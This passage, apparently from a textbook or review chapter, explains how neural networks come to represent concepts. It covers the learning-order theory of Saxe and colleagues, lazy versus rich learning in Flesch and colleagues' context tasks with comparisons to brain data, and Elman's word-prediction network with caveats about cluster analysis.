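The broad distinctions are also the most robust. Rogers and McClelland added random noise to the weights between the input units and the item layer, and averaged the outputs for the canary over 50 trials. At a low noise level of 0.5, the output for "can move" was 0.92 and the output for "can sing" was 0.77. At a noise level of 4.5, "can move" was still 0.58, while "can sing" fell to 0.34. The canary's representation has to move much further to leave the region for animals than to leave the region for canaries. Patients with semantic dementia lose distinctions in a similar order, and may come to call a swan a bird and later just an animal.

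### A theory of the order of learning

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, found an exact formula for this kind of learning by leaving out the S-shaped function. Their network has two sets of weights, W¹ from the items to the hidden layer and W² from there to the properties:

h = W¹x and ŷ = W²h.

In a linear network like this, the hidden layer adds no computing power, because the single set of weights W²W¹ would give the same outputs. But it does change how learning proceeds. The theory assumes that the weights start out small and random, that the input patterns are uncorrelated (as with one input unit per item), and that each learning step is so small that the weight changes average over the whole training set.

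A standard method called singular value decomposition breaks the table of items and properties into modes. Each mode consists of a pattern v over the items, a pattern u over the properties and a strength s, the singular value. One mode might contrast animals with plants and link that contrast to the properties "move" and "roots". A mode with a larger s accounts for more of the table.

For a single mode, the network behaves like a chain of two weights whose product a has to grow to s. If both weights equal c, then a = c². The derivative for each weight is the remaining error, s − a, times the other weight, so

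τ dc/dt = c(s − a), and hence τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where τ sets the unit of time and depends on the step size. Starting from a small value a₀, the solution is

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / ( e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀ ).

This is an S-shaped curve. Growth is slow at first because a appears on the right-hand side of the equation, so both weights get very little correction while they are tiny. a comes within a₀ of s after about (τ/s) ln(s/a₀), so a mode with half the strength takes roughly twice as long. A network without a hidden layer has only one weight per mode. If that weight starts at zero, it follows s(1 − e^(−t/τ)), so every mode is half learned at 0.69τ regardless of its strength, and the network would learn broad and narrow distinctions at the same time.

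### Canary, salmon, oak and rose

Saxe and colleagues illustrate the theory with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. In a version with seven properties, all four can grow, the two animals can move and the two plants have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary can fly, the salmon can swim, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. Counting the properties that each pair of items has in common gives this table:

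| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Salmon | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Oak | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Rose | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A pattern over the items belongs to a mode if multiplying this table by it returns the same pattern scaled by a factor, s². The uniform pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) has a factor of 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7, and the plant–animal pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) has a factor of 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. The pattern (1, −1, 0, 0), which separates the canary from the salmon, has a factor of 3 − 2 = 1, and so does (0, 0, 1, −1), which separates the oak from the rose. The singular values are therefore √7, √3, 1 and 1, or about 2.65, 1.73, 1 and 1.

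With a₀ = 0.01, the formula puts the halfway points of these modes at 1.05τ, 1.49τ and, for the last two, 2.30τ. In the hidden layer, an item's position along each mode is √a times its entry in v (scaled so that the squares of the entries add up to 1). This gives the distances between items at each stage:

| Time (in units of τ) | Plant–animal split learned | Splits within pairs learned | Distance canary–salmon | Distance canary–oak | Output "fly" for salmon |
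|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 1.0 | 16% | 7% | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| 1.8 | 75% | 27% | 0.73 | 1.25 | 0.30 |
| 4.0 | 100% | 97% | 1.39 | 1.64 | 0.02 |

The network finishes learning the uniform mode first, but this mode moves all four items equally, so it doesn't change the distances between them. At 1.8τ, the canary is 1.7 times as far from the oak as from the salmon, but by 4τ it is only 1.2 times as far. Anyone who measured the network halfway through training would overestimate how sharply it separates animals from plants by the end.

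The last column shows a mistake that is not in any training example. After the network has learned that the salmon is an animal, but before it has learned how the salmon differs from the canary, it partly attributes flying to the salmon. Saxe and colleagues plot the same rise and fall in this kind of error and compare it with children's belief that worms have bones. They prove that such errors never appear in a network without a hidden layer.

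The theory determines the hidden vectors only up to a rotation. Two networks that learn the same table from different small starting weights will therefore have different activity in every unit, but nearly the same distances between items. If the starting weights are large, the distances may differ too.

The equations do not inherently favour broad categories. If the canary and the rose shared three more properties, and the salmon and the oak shared three others, the split between these unnatural pairs would have a strength of √7, against √3 for plants and animals, and the network would learn it first. Rogers and McClelland similarly argue that a network would be slow to distinguish toys from tools, although the distinction is broad, because the items in each group have so little in common. The hierarchy in Rumelhart's network comes from the training facts, which people chose by hand from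 Quillian's tree. A later project, *Extending the Rogers and McClelland Model of Semantic Cognition (2003)*, works from raw pixels and reports recreating several of the earlier results. For language models, *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces a similar geometry to the statistics of text.

The linear theory can't account for the later hidden layer, though. If relation units fed a linear hidden layer, each relation would add the same vector to every item, so the distances between items would not change. Regrouping depends on the S-shaped function, which Saxe and colleagues left out. For the item layer of the original network, they rely on the resemblance between two plots of how the items move apart, which is good evidence for the order of learning but weaker evidence for the exact distances.

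### Features that are easy or early

In the linear theory, the training data determine each mode's final strength, however late the network learns it, so one could read the importance of a distinction from the geometry of a fully trained network. Work by Lampinen and colleagues gives reason to doubt this for networks in general. Their network got both an easy and a hard classification right, but the easy one explained far more of the variance. The two mattered equally to the task, so the difference in variance can't reflect how much the outputs depended on each.

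One cause is the order of learning. Networks usually learn simple features first, and whatever they learn first tends to take up more of the representation. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature before the easy one, the gap between the two narrowed but did not close. Their earlier paper, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), reports similar biases towards features that are more common in the data, and biases that depend on where a feature occurs in a sequence.

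Complexity may also matter because it affects how many ways a feature can be represented. Lampinen and colleagues point out that all the natural ways to represent a linear feature (one that a weighted sum of the inputs can compute) are equivalent up to a linear transformation, while a nonlinear feature can have several representations that are not equivalent in this sense. This would help explain why networks trained on the same hard task did not look particularly similar to one another.

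Rumelhart's network learns the split between plants and animals first, and that split also accounts for more of how the properties vary together than any other. Both would enlarge the distance between plants and animals, and their effects can't be separated from the plots alone. One could separate them by training the network on the differences between individual species first, adding the broader properties later, and comparing the final distances with those from ordinary training. This problem affects the "queem" test less, because the test measures how the network generalises from its geometry, regardless of how that geometry arose.

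## Networks trained on two rules for the same stimuli

The relation units in Rumelhart's network act as context cues, because the correct answer about a canary depends on whether the relation is "can" or "is". It is easier to see what happens to a distinction that matters under one cue but not another in a task with only two cues. In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) gave such a task to artificial networks and to people.

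### Trees, blobs and rewards

The human participants saw pictures of trees that varied in five steps of leaf density and five steps of branch density. The colour of a frame around each picture indicated one of two gardens, and the participants had to decide whether to plant the tree there. Leaf density determined the reward in one garden and branch density determined it in the other, which the participants had to learn from the rewards.

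Flesch and colleagues trained the networks on 5-by-5-pixel images of blurred blobs instead of trees. Each blob is centred at one of five horizontal positions, x, and one of five vertical positions, y, both numbered from −2 to 2. The correct output is x in task A and y in task B, so a blob at (2, −1) should produce 2 in task A and −1 in task B.

Each network has 25 input units for the pixels and two for the context cue. These feed 100 hidden units, which output their total input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A single output unit sums the hidden units' activity, weighted by what are called the readout weights. The experimenters trained the networks on a mixture of both tasks for 10,000 updates, using the squared difference between predicted and actual reward as the error. They varied the initial weight scale, which sets the spread of the random weights into the hidden layer, from 0.01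 to 3, and trained 30 networks at each scale. The initial spread of the readout weights was the same in every network.

### Lazy and rich learning

The two-weight chain from the theory by Saxe and colleagues also shows why the starting scale matters. Let w be the weight into the hidden unit and a the readout weight, with a target of 1 for their product. As before, each weight changes in proportion to the remaining error times the other weight, but here the weights start out unequal. If w is large and a is small, nearly all the learning happens in a. With very small steps, w² − a² stays constant, so its starting value and the target determine the final weights. The output initially changes at a rate proportional to w² + a².

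| Hidden weight w at start | Readout weight a at start | w at end | a at end | Initial w² + a² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 3.02 | 0.33 | 9.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Both chains reach the correct output. The first reaches it quickly and hardly changes its hidden weight, which is why theorists call this regime lazy. The second chain's hidden weight grows a hundredfold, in a regime theorists call rich.

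In a full network with large starting weights, each hidden unit responds to an arbitrary mixture of blob position and context. A hundred such mixtures roughly preserve the distances between inputs. Training barely changes this layer and finds readout weights that produce the right answer from it. The lazy networks of Flesch and colleagues learned up to ten times faster than the rich ones.

With small starting weights, the hidden layer is barely active at first, so its weights have to grow, and the error determines how. In task A the reward never depends on y, so a unit that is active only in task A gets no systematic correction towards encoding y. The network can create such units through the weights from the context cue. Suppose a unit receives x from the pixels, and the context cue adds 2 in task A and subtracts 2 in task B. In task A its input is x + 2, and its activity rises from 0 to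 4 as the blob moves from left to right. In task B its input, x − 2, is never positive, so the unit stays off. A second unit that receives y instead of x and has the opposite context weights encodes y in task B and stays off in task A. This resembles the way relation units silenced hidden units in Rumelhart's network.

Up to about 60 per cent of the hidden units in the rich networks were active in only one task. When the experimenters switched these units off, accuracy fell to about 70 per cent, roughly what a network could achieve using one compromise rule for both tasks. Switching off the units that were active in both tasks did not reduce accuracy. In the lazy networks, it made little difference which group they switched off.

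### Two geometries for the same four blobs

Four blobs at the corners of a smaller grid are enough to show the two resulting geometries. The third coordinate in the table is the context (0 for task A, 1 for task B).

| Blob (x, y) | Grid, task A | Grid, task B | Orthogonal, task A | Orthogonal, task B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | (−1, −1, 0) | (−1, −1, 1) | (−1, 0, 0) | (0, −1, 1) |
| (−1, 1) | (−1, 1, 0) | (−1, 1, 1) | (−1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1) |
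| (1, −1) | (1, −1, 0) | (1, −1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, −1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1) |

In the grid geometry, the blobs form a square in each task, and one square lies directly above the other. Every blob keeps its neighbours when the cue changes. In the orthogonal geometry, each square collapses into a line, and the two lines are at right angles. The blobs (1, 1) and (1, −1) coincide in task A but are two units apart in task B. This collapse is called compression of the irrelevant dimension. In trained networks it is only partial, so the blobs in each task form a narrow rectangle.

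In the orthogonal geometry, adding the first two coordinates gives x in task A and y in task B, so the readout needs only three dimensions. No weighted sum of the three grid coordinates can give the right reward in both tasks. Switching from task A to task B changes only the context coordinate, which shifts the sum by the same amount for every blob, but the reward for (1, −1) has to fall and the reward for (−1, 1) has to rise. A lazy network must therefore also use lower-variance dimensions that the grid description leaves out. In the simulations, nine principal components covered 95 per cent of the variance in the lazy networks, and eight of them were needed for full accuracy. In the rich networks, six components covered the same share of the variance, and only three were needed for full accuracy. The rich networks also tolerated more noise in the input.

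Flesch and colleagues used RSA to compare each network's distances with those of the two geometries. The grid fitted the lazy networks best, and the orthogonal geometry fitted the rich ones best. A third candidate, in which blobs with the same reward in the two tasks lie side by side, fitted worse than both.

All the networks had learned from the same blobs, cues and rewards, so the differences in geometry came from their starting weights rather than the feedback. But the starting weights do not permanently fix the outcome. In a supplementary simulation, Flesch and colleagues added a penalty on large weights, much like Hinton's weight decay, and networks that had started with large weights also developed task-specific representations.

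Under the working definition, the rich hidden layer learned concepts, because training led it to group blobs by column in task A and by row in task B. The lazy hidden layer did not learn to group them this way, although the network's answers were just as good. We therefore can't tell from correct answers alone whether a network has learned a concept in its hidden layer or only a way to read one out.

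### Comparison with human brain activity

The human participants practised for 900 trials, one garden at a time, and their accuracy rose from 64 to 88 per cent. The next day, 31 of them did the task in a brain scanner, with the two gardens mixed. For each brain region, Flesch and colleagues computed the distances between the activity patterns for all 50 combinations of tree and garden, then fitted seven candidate geometries to those distances simultaneously. The table gives t-values (the average fit divided by its standard error) for three of the candidates. Values above about 2.6 pass the study's corrected threshold.

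| Region | Grid | Orthogonal | Branch density only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early visual cortex | 3.46 | 1.76 | 4.74 |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | 0.60 | 8.18 | 0.19 |
| Posterior parietal cortex | 1.31 | 7.77 | −0.35 |
| Mid-cingulate cortex | 1.08 | 7.17 | −0.50 |

Visual cortex mostly encoded how the tree looked, whichever garden it was in. The other three regions, which support decisions and control, had the geometry of a rich network. Participants whose brain activity matched this geometry more closely applied the two rules more cleanly, with rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.38 across the three regions.

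The evidence that the human code is low-dimensional is more mixed. Explaining 95 per cent of the variance took 15 to 19 principal components in these three regions and nine in visual cortex, though one might expect the opposite. Flesch and colleagues reply that two components were enough to detect the orthogonal pattern, so the task-related activity may be low-dimensional even if the activity as a whole is not.

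Flesch and colleagues use the starting scale to produce different geometries, not to model synapses, so the match doesn't imply that connections in the human brain start out weak. They also trained their networks on both tasks together, which avoids the forgetting that can occur when a network learns tasks one after another.

In a setup closer to the human task, Flesch and colleagues trained a deep image-recognition network on the tree pictures themselves, with the coloured frame as the only cue. With small starting weights, its early layers had a grid geometry, its middle layers had an orthogonal one, and its last layers placed trees with equal rewards close together. One trained network can have several geometries for the same stimuli, so researchers have to specify the layer when they make claims about its concepts.

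### Irrelevant information in monkey prefrontal cortex

An earlier experiment had suggested that the brain does not filter out the irrelevant dimension at all. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), Mante, Sussillo and colleagues trained two macaques to look at moving coloured dots and report either the main direction of motion or the main colour, depending on a mark on the screen. They made 1,402 recordings of single neurons and small groups of neurons in and around the frontal eye field, part of prefrontal cortex.

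They then looked for the directions in neural activity space that corresponded to motion, colour and the animal's choice. In one monkey, strong motion that was irrelevant to the task shifted the activity further along the motion direction than relevant motion of medium strength did, yet the irrelevant motion had almost no effect on the animal's choices. The same was true of irrelevant colour. In the second monkey, the motion results were similar, but the colour signal was too ambiguous to interpret.

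Mante and colleagues wanted to find out how a system could ignore information it still carries, so they trained a recurrent network, in which units feed activity back to one another and each state depends on the one before. The network received noisy motion and colour signals and a context cue, and had to output +1 or −1 at the end. Its units carried both signals regardless of which one was relevant, as the monkeys' neurons did.

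In each context, the trained network has a line of resting states, called a line attractor. The position of the network's activity along this line records the evidence so far. A brief pulse of motion or colour pushes the activity off the line, and it then returns. Near the line, the activity changes approximately as dx/dt = Mx, where x is the displacement from a resting state and the matrix M depends on the learned weights. The selection vector s satisfies sM = 0, so s·x stays constant while the activity returns to the line. If we scale s so that s·x = 1 for a unit step along the line, a pulse u moves the resting position by s·u.

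For example, the network's activity might have three coordinates, for the line, motion and colour. A motion pulse might be (0.5, 1, 0) and a colour pulse (0.5, 0, 1), so each at first moves the activity 0.5 along the line. If the selection vector is (1, 0.5, −0.5) when motion is relevant, the motion pulse ends up at 1 along the line and the colour pulse at 0. If it is (1, −0.5, 0.5) when colour is relevant, the colour pulse ends up at 1 and the motion pulse at 0. The irrelevant pulse enters the network at full strength, and the network then undoes its effect on the decision.

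Training shaped the recurrent weights that determine the selection vector, so this is not lazy learning, even though the network still represents the irrelevant dimension. Recurrent networks do not always preserve irrelevant information, however. The review *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (2022) describes recurrent networks that developed task-specific representations, similar to those of rich learning, when their tasks required flexible responses.

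### What would decide between filtering and late selection

Part of the disagreement is about timing. Flesch and colleagues reanalysed the monkey recordings, focusing on the period from 300 to 600 milliseconds after the dots appeared. In one monkey, the orthogonal geometry fitted best in this period, while earlier activity was more like a grid. They reproduced the shift in a small recurrent network whose context cue gradually suppresses the irrelevant feature. Mante and colleagues had also seen the motion and colour signals fade before the dots disappeared, but their network did not reproduce this.

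The second monkey's recordings support the orthogonal account less, since a single feature dominated them. Flesch and colleagues had mixed up the labels for colour and motion in their figures of the monkey data, and published a correction in December 2022 after the researchers who ran the 2013 study pointed out the error.

Better analysis of the same recordings may not settle the matter. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, confirmed that prefrontal activity carries both relevant and irrelevant information and that the way it encodes this information changes over time. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, then found that a model in which context changes the recurrent dynamics and a model in which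 it slightly changes the inputs performed equally well when fitted to prefrontal recordings.

Recording simultaneously from prefrontal cortex and the areas that feed it would show whether the inputs change with context. Mante and colleagues mention finding no consistent change in one visual area of one monkey, but the changes the second model requires are subtle. A more direct test would be to wait until late in a trial and then stimulate the neurons that carry the irrelevant feature. If the cue has silenced these neurons, weak stimulation should have little effect. If selection happens through recurrent dynamics, the activity should shift towards a choice and then return.

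### Tests and revisions of the two regimes

Flesch and colleagues left open whether rich networks generalise better. In *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025), only the rich networks gave correct answers for inputs they had not seen in training. The rich network was also more robust to noise in its internal activity, but noise that moved a stimulus along the range of possible inputs affected both rich and lazy networks about equally. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) found a similar contrast for judgements of equality. Rich networks learned the task from few training symbols, which the paper calls conceptual behaviour. Lazy networks needed many more symbols and depended on the size of the input, which it calls perceptual behaviour.

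*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats the two regimes as the ends of a continuum, where a network's position depends on both the overall scale of its starting weights and their relative scale across layers. It finds that intermediate regimes sometimes generalise best. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) varied the rank of the starting weights, which is the number of independent directions in the weight matrix, and found that this also affected the regime and the geometry. Its tests included the context task that Mante and colleagues had used.

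The basic effect of scale still holds. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the same network can learn in either regime, depending on how strongly its output is scaled. It is harder to explain why the regimes behave differently. *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (2026) multiplies all the starting weights by factors between 0.001 and 2, and notes that this changes the course of optimisation as well as the dimensionality of the representations. A benefit of rich learning may therefore not come from low dimensionality.

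*Spontaneous emergence of context-dependent statistical learning in humans and neural networks* raises a different objection, to models that receive an unambiguous context signal as part of their input. The blob networks have two units that only signal the context, whereas people often have to work out for themselves that the rule has changed. The objection applies less to the tree-picture network, which had to extract the context cue, the frame, from the image, but that cue was still perfectly reliable.

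How different two networks appear also depends on the measure. RSA clearly separated the rich and lazy blob networks. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) compared rich and lazy networks on a task with circular classes and found them almost identical by several standard measures. A measure based on distances along the curved surface that the activation vectors form did distinguish them, mainly because of differences near class boundaries.

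## Elman's word prediction network

In most of the networks described so far, the experimenter presents each item separately and adds a cue if the correct answer depends on a context. In a sentence, the earlier words are the context for the next one. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Jeffrey Elman (1990) trained a network to take in short sentences one word at a time and predict each following word. Its inputs did not encode grammar or meaning, so the network could learn about the words only from their order.

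### Copying the hidden layer

A network can receive a whole sequence at once, with a separate group of input units for each position. Elman objects that this limits the sequence's length and makes the same pattern look different when it starts later. For example, 011100000 and 000111000 both contain a run of three ones, but they share only one active unit.

He instead added a set of context units, one for each hidden unit. After each step, the program copies the hidden layer's activity into the context units, and at the next step the hidden layer receives this copy together with the new input. Michael Jordan had described a similar network in 1986, but it fed back the output instead of the hidden layer. Elman's version, the simple recurrent network, follows two equations:

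h(t) = σ( W x(t) + U h(t − 1) + b ) and y(t) = σ( V h(t) + c ).

Here x(t) is the input at step t, h(t) is the hidden vector and y(t) is the output. W, U and V are tables of weights, b and c are constant offsets, and σ is the S-shaped function, applied to each unit. With one input unit per word, W x(t) is the list of weights leading out of the current word's unit.

As a small example, suppose a network with two hidden units and no offsets runs for two steps. "Chase" sends −1 to the first unit and 1 to the second, and "boy" sends 2 to the first and 0 to the second. Each hidden unit also receives twice its own previous value minus twice the other unit's previous value. The context units start at 0.5, as in Elman's simulations.

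| Step | Input | Context units | Total input | Hidden vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | chase | (0.50, 0.50) | (−1, 1) | (0.27, 0.73) |
| 2 | boy | (0.27, 0.73) | (1.08, 0.92) | (0.75, 0.72) |

If "boy" had come first, the two context values would have cancelled out and its hidden vector would have been (0.88, 0.50). The network copies only the previous hidden state, but that state depends on the one before it, so information about earlier words can persist.

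The only feedback is the next item in the sequence. The program compares the output with that item and uses backpropagation to adjust W, U and V, treating the copied values as ordinary input. The error therefore goes back only as far as the context units, although activity travels forward through many steps. Chater and Conkey (1992), in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe this point as a bottleneck. The network can learn to use a distant input only if some trace of it has survived in the copied values. A trace is likely to survive if the same information also helps predict the items in between.

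To test this, they trained networks to repeat a random series of bits after a fixed delay, so the bits in between did not help predict the output. Networks with copied context could learn only short delays, and needed relatively many hidden units to do so. Networks trained by propagating error back five steps did much better. Elman's method takes little computation, but it is poor at learning dependencies that are unrelated to the intervening material.

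### Bits and letters

Elman first tried the network on a sequential version of exclusive-or, the rule that gives 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. In a sequence of 3,000 bits, every third bit was the exclusive-or of the previous two, and the others were random. After 600 passes through the sequence, the error of a network with two hidden units fell at every third bit and stayed high elsewhere. One hidden unit was highly active when successive bits were the same, and the other when they alternated. According to Elman, networks that receive both bits at once learn a different solution, so presenting the bits one after another can change what the hidden units represent.

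In another simulation, the letters b, d and g came in random order, but b was always followed by one a, d by two i's and g by three u's. The network could not predict which consonant would come next, but it could predict when a consonant would come. Each letter was a pattern of six features, and the error for the feature "consonant" stayed low even where the error for the whole letter was high. Similarly, a network can usually predict no more about the next word than its class.

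### Twenty-nine words in 10,000 sentences

For the main experiment, a program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 11 verbs and 18 nouns. Typical sentences are "woman smash plate" and "cat move". The program filled in templates such as "human noun, verb of eating, food noun", choosing suitable words at random. It then joined the sentences, with no markers between them, into one stream of 27,354 words (the paper also prints 27,534 and 27,454).

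The network had 31 input units, 150 hidden units, 150 context units and 31 output units. The input and output layers each had one unit for each word and two spare units for later simulations. As in Hinton's family tree network, the input code made no two words more similar than any other two. Elman trained the network on six passes through the stream.

The templates determine which nouns and verbs can appear next to each other. The table below summarises the 16 that Elman lists (he gives the number as 15 in the text), with one example of each kind of verb. The last column is based on the assumption that the program used all the templates equally often.

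| Noun type | Verbs that can follow | Verbs that can precede | Share of occurrences at the start of a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human (man, woman) | eat, smell, smash, think, chase, move | chase, eat | 78% |
| Animal (cat, mouse) | eat, chase, move | chase, eat | 67% |
| Aggressor (dragon, monster) | smash, eat | none | 100% |
| Object (book, rock) | move | smell, move | 25% |
| Breakable (glass, plate) | none | smash | 0% |
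| Food (cookie, sandwich) | none | eat | 0% |

### Why the raw error misleads

After training, the network had an error of 0.88 by Elman's measure, which at first sight suggests that it barely learned the task. A network that switches off all its output units has an error of 1.0, because only one of the 31 units should be on.

But no network could predict these words exactly. Suppose a word follows a certain beginning with probability q, and its output unit has activity o. The expected squared error is then

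q(1 − o)² + (1 − q)o²,

and its derivative with respect to o is 2(o − q). The error is therefore lowest when o = q, so training on the actual next words pushes each output towards the probability of its word. If eight words are equally likely to come next, the best outputs are 0.125 for each, and the squared errors still add up to 0.875.

Elman therefore compared the network's outputs with probabilities calculated from the training sentences. For each word in a sentence, he found all the sentences that were identical up to that point and recorded how often each word came next. The error against these probabilities was 0.053. He also measured the cosine of the angle between the output and probability vectors, because a network might get the proportions right but not the overall size. The mean cosine was 0.916, where 1 means the proportions match perfectly.

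The network had learned a good deal about word order by either measure. But both figures come from the training sentences, and Elman gives no baseline, such as the score of a system that uses only how often each word follows the current one. Chater and Conkey repeated the experiment and got an error of 0.2, about four times as high. They suggest that this may be because they used one input unit per word, but that is unlikely, since Elman describes the same kind of code.

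### Groups of words in the hidden layer

After training, Elman froze the weights and ran the whole stream through the network again, saving the hidden vector at every word. He averaged the vectors for each of the 29 words and applied hierarchical clustering to the averages.

The tree has two main branches, for verbs and nouns. The verbs divide into those that always take an object, such as "chase", those that never take one, such as "think", and those whose object is optional, such as "move". The nouns divide into animate and inanimate. Among the animate nouns, humans are separate from animals, and "lion", "dragon" and "monster" are separate from "mouse", "cat" and "dog". The inanimate nouns divide into breakable things, food, and objects like "book" and "rock" that can be the subject of "move".

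The training signal explains many of these distinctions. A noun at the start of a sentence is followed by a verb, whereas a verb is often followed by a noun. "Woman" can precede "think", but "cat" can't. As in Rumelhart's network, items with similar correct outputs should move closer together.

This can't be the whole explanation, however. In the templates, "glass" and "cookie" occur only at the end of a sentence, so the next word is always the first word of a randomly chosen sentence. The feedback therefore doesn't train the network to separate the two, yet the network groups "glass" with the breakable things and "cookie" with the food. This is probably because "glass" comes after verbs like "smash" and "cookie" comes after "eat", so the context units hold different values when the two nouns arrive.

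Chater and Conkey examined more directly how the clusters relate to the text. When they averaged the hidden vectors by current word, as Elman had done, nouns and verbs were poorly separated. Averaging by the word that the network had to predict gave much better groups. They then clustered words without the network, describing each word by the probabilities of the words that follow it. The result closely resembled the tree they had made by averaging over the current word. The hidden layer had picked up real regularities of the text, but counting which words follow each word also reveals them.

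### Plate's warning about averages

Elman reports in a footnote that Tony Plate warned him about averaging the vectors. Hidden activity depends heavily on the preceding words, and words of the same class have similar predecessors. The average vectors for words of the same class could therefore be similar even if the network had learned nothing.

The update equation shows how this can happen. If w is the list of weights leading out of a word's input unit, and h̄ is the average hidden vector just before that word, the word's average total input is

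w + U h̄ + b.

"Cookie" and "sandwich" both follow verbs of eating, so h̄ is nearly the same for both, and so is the term U h̄, even if all the weights still have their random starting values. A tree of averages might therefore group foods together without any training, because they follow similar words.

Plate proposed clustering the individual vectors instead, which should always be closer to other vectors of the same word than to those of different words. Elman did this for the whole stream. The tree was too large to print, but he reports that its upper part was identical to the tree of averages. Each word's branch split further into its individual occurrences, and none fell in another word's branch.

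This result rules out one version of the problem, in which only the averages of the vectors form groups and the individual vectors are disordered. It is weaker evidence that training produced the groups, because an untrained network can also keep the vectors of each input together. In *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, Kolen (1994) fed strings of up to eight letters from a small artificial grammar to an untrained network with two hidden units and random weights. The hidden vectors clustered by the last two letters.

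Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, explain why this happens when the weights are small. Let f be the function that updates the hidden vector for a given input. With small weights, there is a constant C below 1 such that, for any two hidden vectors p and q,

|f(p) − f(q)| ≤ C |p − q|.

Each input that two sequences share therefore brings their hidden vectors closer. After r shared inputs, the distance is at most C^r times the original distance. If C is 0.5, five shared words reduce the distance to at most about 3 per cent of the original. Two occurrences of "boy" share at least their last input, so their vectors may be close before the network has learned anything.

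Kolen concludes that cluster analysis gives no useful insight into how recurrent networks process information. Tiňo and colleagues, however, argue that the clusters in an untrained network are meaningful, because sequences with the same recent inputs often continue in the same way. They still advise comparing a trained network with predictive models extracted from it before training, to see how much training has added.

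Elman does not report comparing his word network's representations before and after training. Such a comparison would be most informative for the upper branches of the tree. In an untrained network, the input weights of "cat" have no more in common with those of "mouse" than with those of "eat", so only the preceding words could make the animals' representations similar. If the animal group were much tighter after training than before, learning would be the better explanation. *Toward a Connectionist Model of Recursion in Human Linguistic Performance* (1999) compared a network's internal representations before and after training on recursive sentences.

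The accuracy of Elman's network also suggests that it learned something, since random weights would not give the right probabilities. But Kolen points out that the output weights can adapt to whatever clusters the hidden layer already has, much as they did in the lazy networks of the previous section.

### Types and tokens

A type is the word itself, and a token is one occurrence of it. "Boy chase boy" contains two tokens of the type "boy". A system that understands sentences has to treat both tokens as the same word but also distinguish them, because one boy is chasing the other. Symbolic systems often do this by attaching an index to each token, as in boy₁ and boy₂.

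Elman argues that his network's geometry can do the same without an index. All tokens of "boy" lie in one region, which identifies the type, and their exact positions within it distinguish the tokens. No two tokens of a word had identical vectors.

Within the region for "boy", tokens from the start of a sentence formed one group and tokens from the end formed another, with some exceptions. The tokens from the end were also grouped by the words before them. The region for "girl" had the same internal arrangement. In Elman's notation, John₁ has the same spatial relation to John₂ as Mary₁ has to Mary₂.

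The update equation partly explains this parallel. The current word and the context add to the total input separately, so changing the context from h₁ to h₂ adds U(h₂ − h₁) whatever the current word is. In the two-unit example, putting "chase" before either "boy" or "girl" lowers the first unit's total input by 0.92 and raises the second's by 0.92. The S-shaped function distorts these changes, so the resulting shifts in the hidden vectors are only roughly parallel. An untrained network would probably show some of this parallel structure too, though training affects U and therefore which differences in context are large.

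A word's vector varies from token to token, but only some of this variation helps the network predict the next word. A verb follows "boy" at the start of a sentence, while the first noun of the next sentence follows "boy" at the end. Since the stream has no full stops, the network needs different vectors for the two in order to predict well. When "boy" ends a sentence, the verb before it no longer helps with prediction, because the next sentence is unrelated, yet the vector still retains a trace of that verb.

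In Hinton's and Rumelhart's networks, the wiring gave each item one fixed vector in the first hidden layer. The only comparable thing in Elman's network is the fixed set of weights leading out of each input unit. Elman says it would be wrong to call the hidden patterns word representations in the conventional sense, because they also reflect the preceding context. "Boy" is stable across contexts only in that its hidden patterns stay in the same region, near those for "girl". If a concept must have the same vector each time, this hidden layer contains no concept of a boy. But by the working definition used so far, a region can be enough, provided the network's outputs depend on it.

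### A new word in place of "man"

Elman also tested the influence of context with an invented word, "zog". He kept the trained weights fixed, gave zog an input pattern the network had never received, and generated 10,000 new sentences in which zog replaced "man". In the tree of averaged vectors, zog took the place of "man", next to "woman", "girl" and "boy".

Zog probably used one of the two spare input units. If so, its input weights were untrained, like those of a spare unit in Hinton's network, and could not have carried any information about what kind of word zog was. Its place in the tree must then have come from the context units, which had the same values before zog as they would have had before "man".

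Rumelhart's network could apply what it had learned about birds to the sparrow only after a search for a suitable pattern, whereas Elman's network needed just the sentences surrounding zog. Elman suggests that people could similarly use word order to make intelligent guesses about what a new word means.

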